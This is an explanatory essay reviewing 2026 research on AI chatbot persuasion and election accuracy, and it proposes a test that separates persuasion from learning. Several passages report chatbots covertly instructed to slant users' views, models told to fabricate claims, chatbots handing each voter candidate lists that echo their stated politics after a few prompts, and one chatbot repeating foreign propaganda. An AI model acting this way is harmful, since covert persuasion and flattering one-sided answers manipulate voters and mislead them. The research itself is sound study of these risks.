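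The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to make up information, it was no more persuasive than when it had ordinary instructions to use facts (the estimate was 0.7 points lower, p = .16). This was a mild test, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 points. But across all conditions, the researchers also found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasion once they accounted for the total number of claims. Training models on earlier persuasive conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 points but had no detectable effect on persuasion.

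### Agreement and learning

These experiments measured how far people agreed with a political position, not what they knew. Suppose a voter becomes more supportive of replacing diesel buses after a chatbot makes 20 claims about the buses. She may have learned something true, believed something false, or been impressed by the number of claims without remembering any. The UK trials also tested knowledge and found no detectable difference when a chatbot argued for one side, but that chatbot was told to use only accurate information.

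*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) came a little closer to measuring learning. Chatbots tried to persuade UK adults to sign real petitions, and people then rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that they had learned new information. The first experiment had 15 versions of the conversation. Support for the petition rose more in versions where people reported learning more (r = 0.87), but signing did not (r = -0.15). A second experiment, with eight strategies, found almost the same correlations (0.85 and -0.16).

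The correlations with signing are imprecise because they compare only 15 versions, so a true correlation as high as about 0.4 would still be compatible with the result. The stronger link, between reported learning and support, doesn't show that people learned anything true, because a false claim also feels like new information to someone who hasn't heard it before.

One-sided arguments don't always make people more certain, either. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports on conversations with chatbots instructed to strengthen or weaken people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. The conversations lowered people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days, and there was no evidence that any of them raised it. But Rathje and colleagues found that chatbots that validated people's views made those people more certain. The two teams gave their chatbots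 different instructions and may have measured different kinds of certainty, so it is hard to say which result would apply to someone who asks an ordinary chatbot to defend their position.

### One open conversation and eight weeks of hints

In most persuasion experiments, researchers pay people to discuss a topic the researchers chose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose their own topics. They built a chatbot with web search and a phone app, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups.

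For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that argued against their views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever this wouldn't seem out of place. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of those groups also had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point in the direction the chatbot argued (interval -1.6 to 3.7). A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved support by 21 points (16.9 to 24.9). On a scale combining three questions, the effect was 0.034 standard deviations for the covert argument and 0.36 for the open conversation.

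In the covert group, basic income came up in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of people never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added an economics story and economic topic suggestions to everyone's home page. But lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. Velez and colleagues estimated that the effect on people who received the argument because of their assignment was still only 0.068 standard deviations.

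The amount of argument may explain more, since the sentences naming basic income came to a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in the open one. That fits the finding that persuasion rises with the number of claims. But the open conversation was also entirely about basic income, and people answered the final questions right after it. An effect that fades within days would look larger in the open group than in the covert group, whose last hint might have come weeks before the questions.

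The voter who asks about clean buses falls between the two groups, because she raises the topic herself and the chatbot doesn't have to wait for a chance to discuss it. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that had similar instructions to present it favourably. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations compared with a balanced chatbot, and a shift of 0.10 standard deviations remained three weeks later. So a hidden slant can noticeably change opinions when the user is already discussing the subject. None of these results show whether people's beliefs about basic income or social media became more accurate.

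### Errors in election answers

A chatbot that doesn't argue for a side can still mislead people by making mistakes. McQue reported for NPR on the eve of the midterms that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong. Her story drew on tests of seven AI tools for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, Gardner (2026) reports that 13.9% of answers about how to vote in an October sample were outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have made someone miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

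On voting questions, one in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in ten of ChatGPT's. Anthropic, which makes Claude, responded that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the testing bypassed its app, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of the NPR story. The nonprofit had compared answers obtained with and without the app and found them similar.

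NPR also ran its own test of five chatbots, using two invented New York voters, one liberal and one conservative. All five chatbots at first declined to recommend candidates. After two or three prompts, some of which said the user was in a hurry, four of them gave both voters a list of candidates to consider. The lists followed each voter's stated views, so a user can make a neutral chatbot one-sided without meaning to.

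Some answers mislead because they contain too little detail. de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026), in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, put questions about voting in ten states to six models in June. They found that 12% of the English answers were outdated or inaccurate. Another 16% were right at the core but incomplete or unclear, for example because they left out a step without which officials could reject a ballot. A fuller answer would have served those voters better. (The researchers chose states with recent rule changes or disputes, so the rates may be lower elsewhere.)

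But each added detail is another chance to be wrong. For The Washington Post, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots write voter guides for addresses in every US county (*We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*). The guides left out the voter's congressional district 48% of the time, and when they named one, it was wrong 22% of the time. ChatGPT, Google AI Mode and Perplexity made the fewest district errors, but only because they usually didn't name a district.

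Error rates per answer are hard to compare when answers differ in length. If each claim has a 3% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, an answer with two claims will contain an error about 6% of the time and one with 15 claims about 37% of the time, even though any single claim is equally trustworthy in both. Gardner reports a clear factual error in 5.1% of all answers, while Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that another tester, Forum AI, found at least one in nearly 36% of election answers. The difference in length could be one reason for the gap, though the questions and the standards for an error probably differed too.

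A long answer can also make a warning easy to miss. Schaul and Duncan often found the advice to check official sources below hundreds of words of partly incorrect information. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), Meta AI repeated a false story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, and cast doubt on it only in the sixth paragraph.

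More encouragingly, chatbots in that test debunked false stories from Russia, China and Iran about three quarters of the time, and left them unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. The models that de la Fuente and colleagues tested also refuted most false claims about elections, and none endorsed more than 4%. But neither test measured how the answers affected readers. The news-format experiment did measure how well people recognized misinformation, but its reported results contradict each other.

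### When persuading someone informs them

Facts can change people's minds because they are true and relevant. If a voter opposes the clean-bus law because she thinks buses have nothing to do with soot, and a chatbot shows her good evidence that they do, she may view the law more favourably because she knows more. A researcher would have to measure both her opinion and her knowledge to record both the persuasion and the learning.

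Some experiments deliberately have a chatbot explain an issue while arguing for one side. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans discuss with ChatGPT an economic misconception they held. A short warning beforehand that the chatbot was politically biased made it less persuasive. Such a warning would be useful if the chatbot were misleading people, but here it made a correction less effective. Persuasion is an improvement when it moves people away from a false belief. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.45 standard deviations on average.

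Detail doesn't by itself mislead people. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the models and instructions that produced the most claims also tended to produce a larger share of false ones, but the false claims didn't make the models detectably more persuasive. A model that made as many claims, all of them accurate, might persuade people just as well and inform them better.

An accurate explanation can still be unfair. A chatbot could truthfully describe the 4,000 new buses, their cleaner exhaust and the fall in soot, but never mention that the winter was unusually wet. The voter would then probably give the law too much credit, and adding more true facts about the buses would make this worse.

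### A test drawn from the conversation

Researchers could separate persuasion from learning by testing people on true and false claims from their own chatbot conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues already had software that could find and score such claims. After each chat, it could pick several true ones and several false ones and ask the user how likely each is to be true.

People can't take this test before the conversation, because nobody knows yet which claims the chatbot will make. Instead, the researchers could pair each user at random with someone who had an unrelated conversation, and give both the same questions. The difference between the two groups' answers would show how much the persuasive conversations changed belief in those claims.

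Suppose people in the unrelated conversations give both true and false claims an average probability of 50%. If users of the persuasive chatbot rate the true claims at 70% but the false ones still at 50%, they have learned something. If they rate both at 70%, they have believed whatever they read and are no better at telling true from false. Their opinions of the policy might move by the same amount in either case, so measuring agreement wouldn't show which had happened. The probability ratings would also show whether people had become surer of the false claims than of the true ones.

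Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) used part of this approach to test articles and chatbots that warn people about election misinformation. Among other outcomes, they measured how much 5,432 registered US voters believed false election claims. Belief in false claims would also fall if people became doubtful of everything, so a test needs true claims as well.

It would also need questions about relevant facts the chatbot left out. Researchers could ask a voter who had heard only about the buses what else might have reduced the soot, and how much of the drop she would credit to the law.
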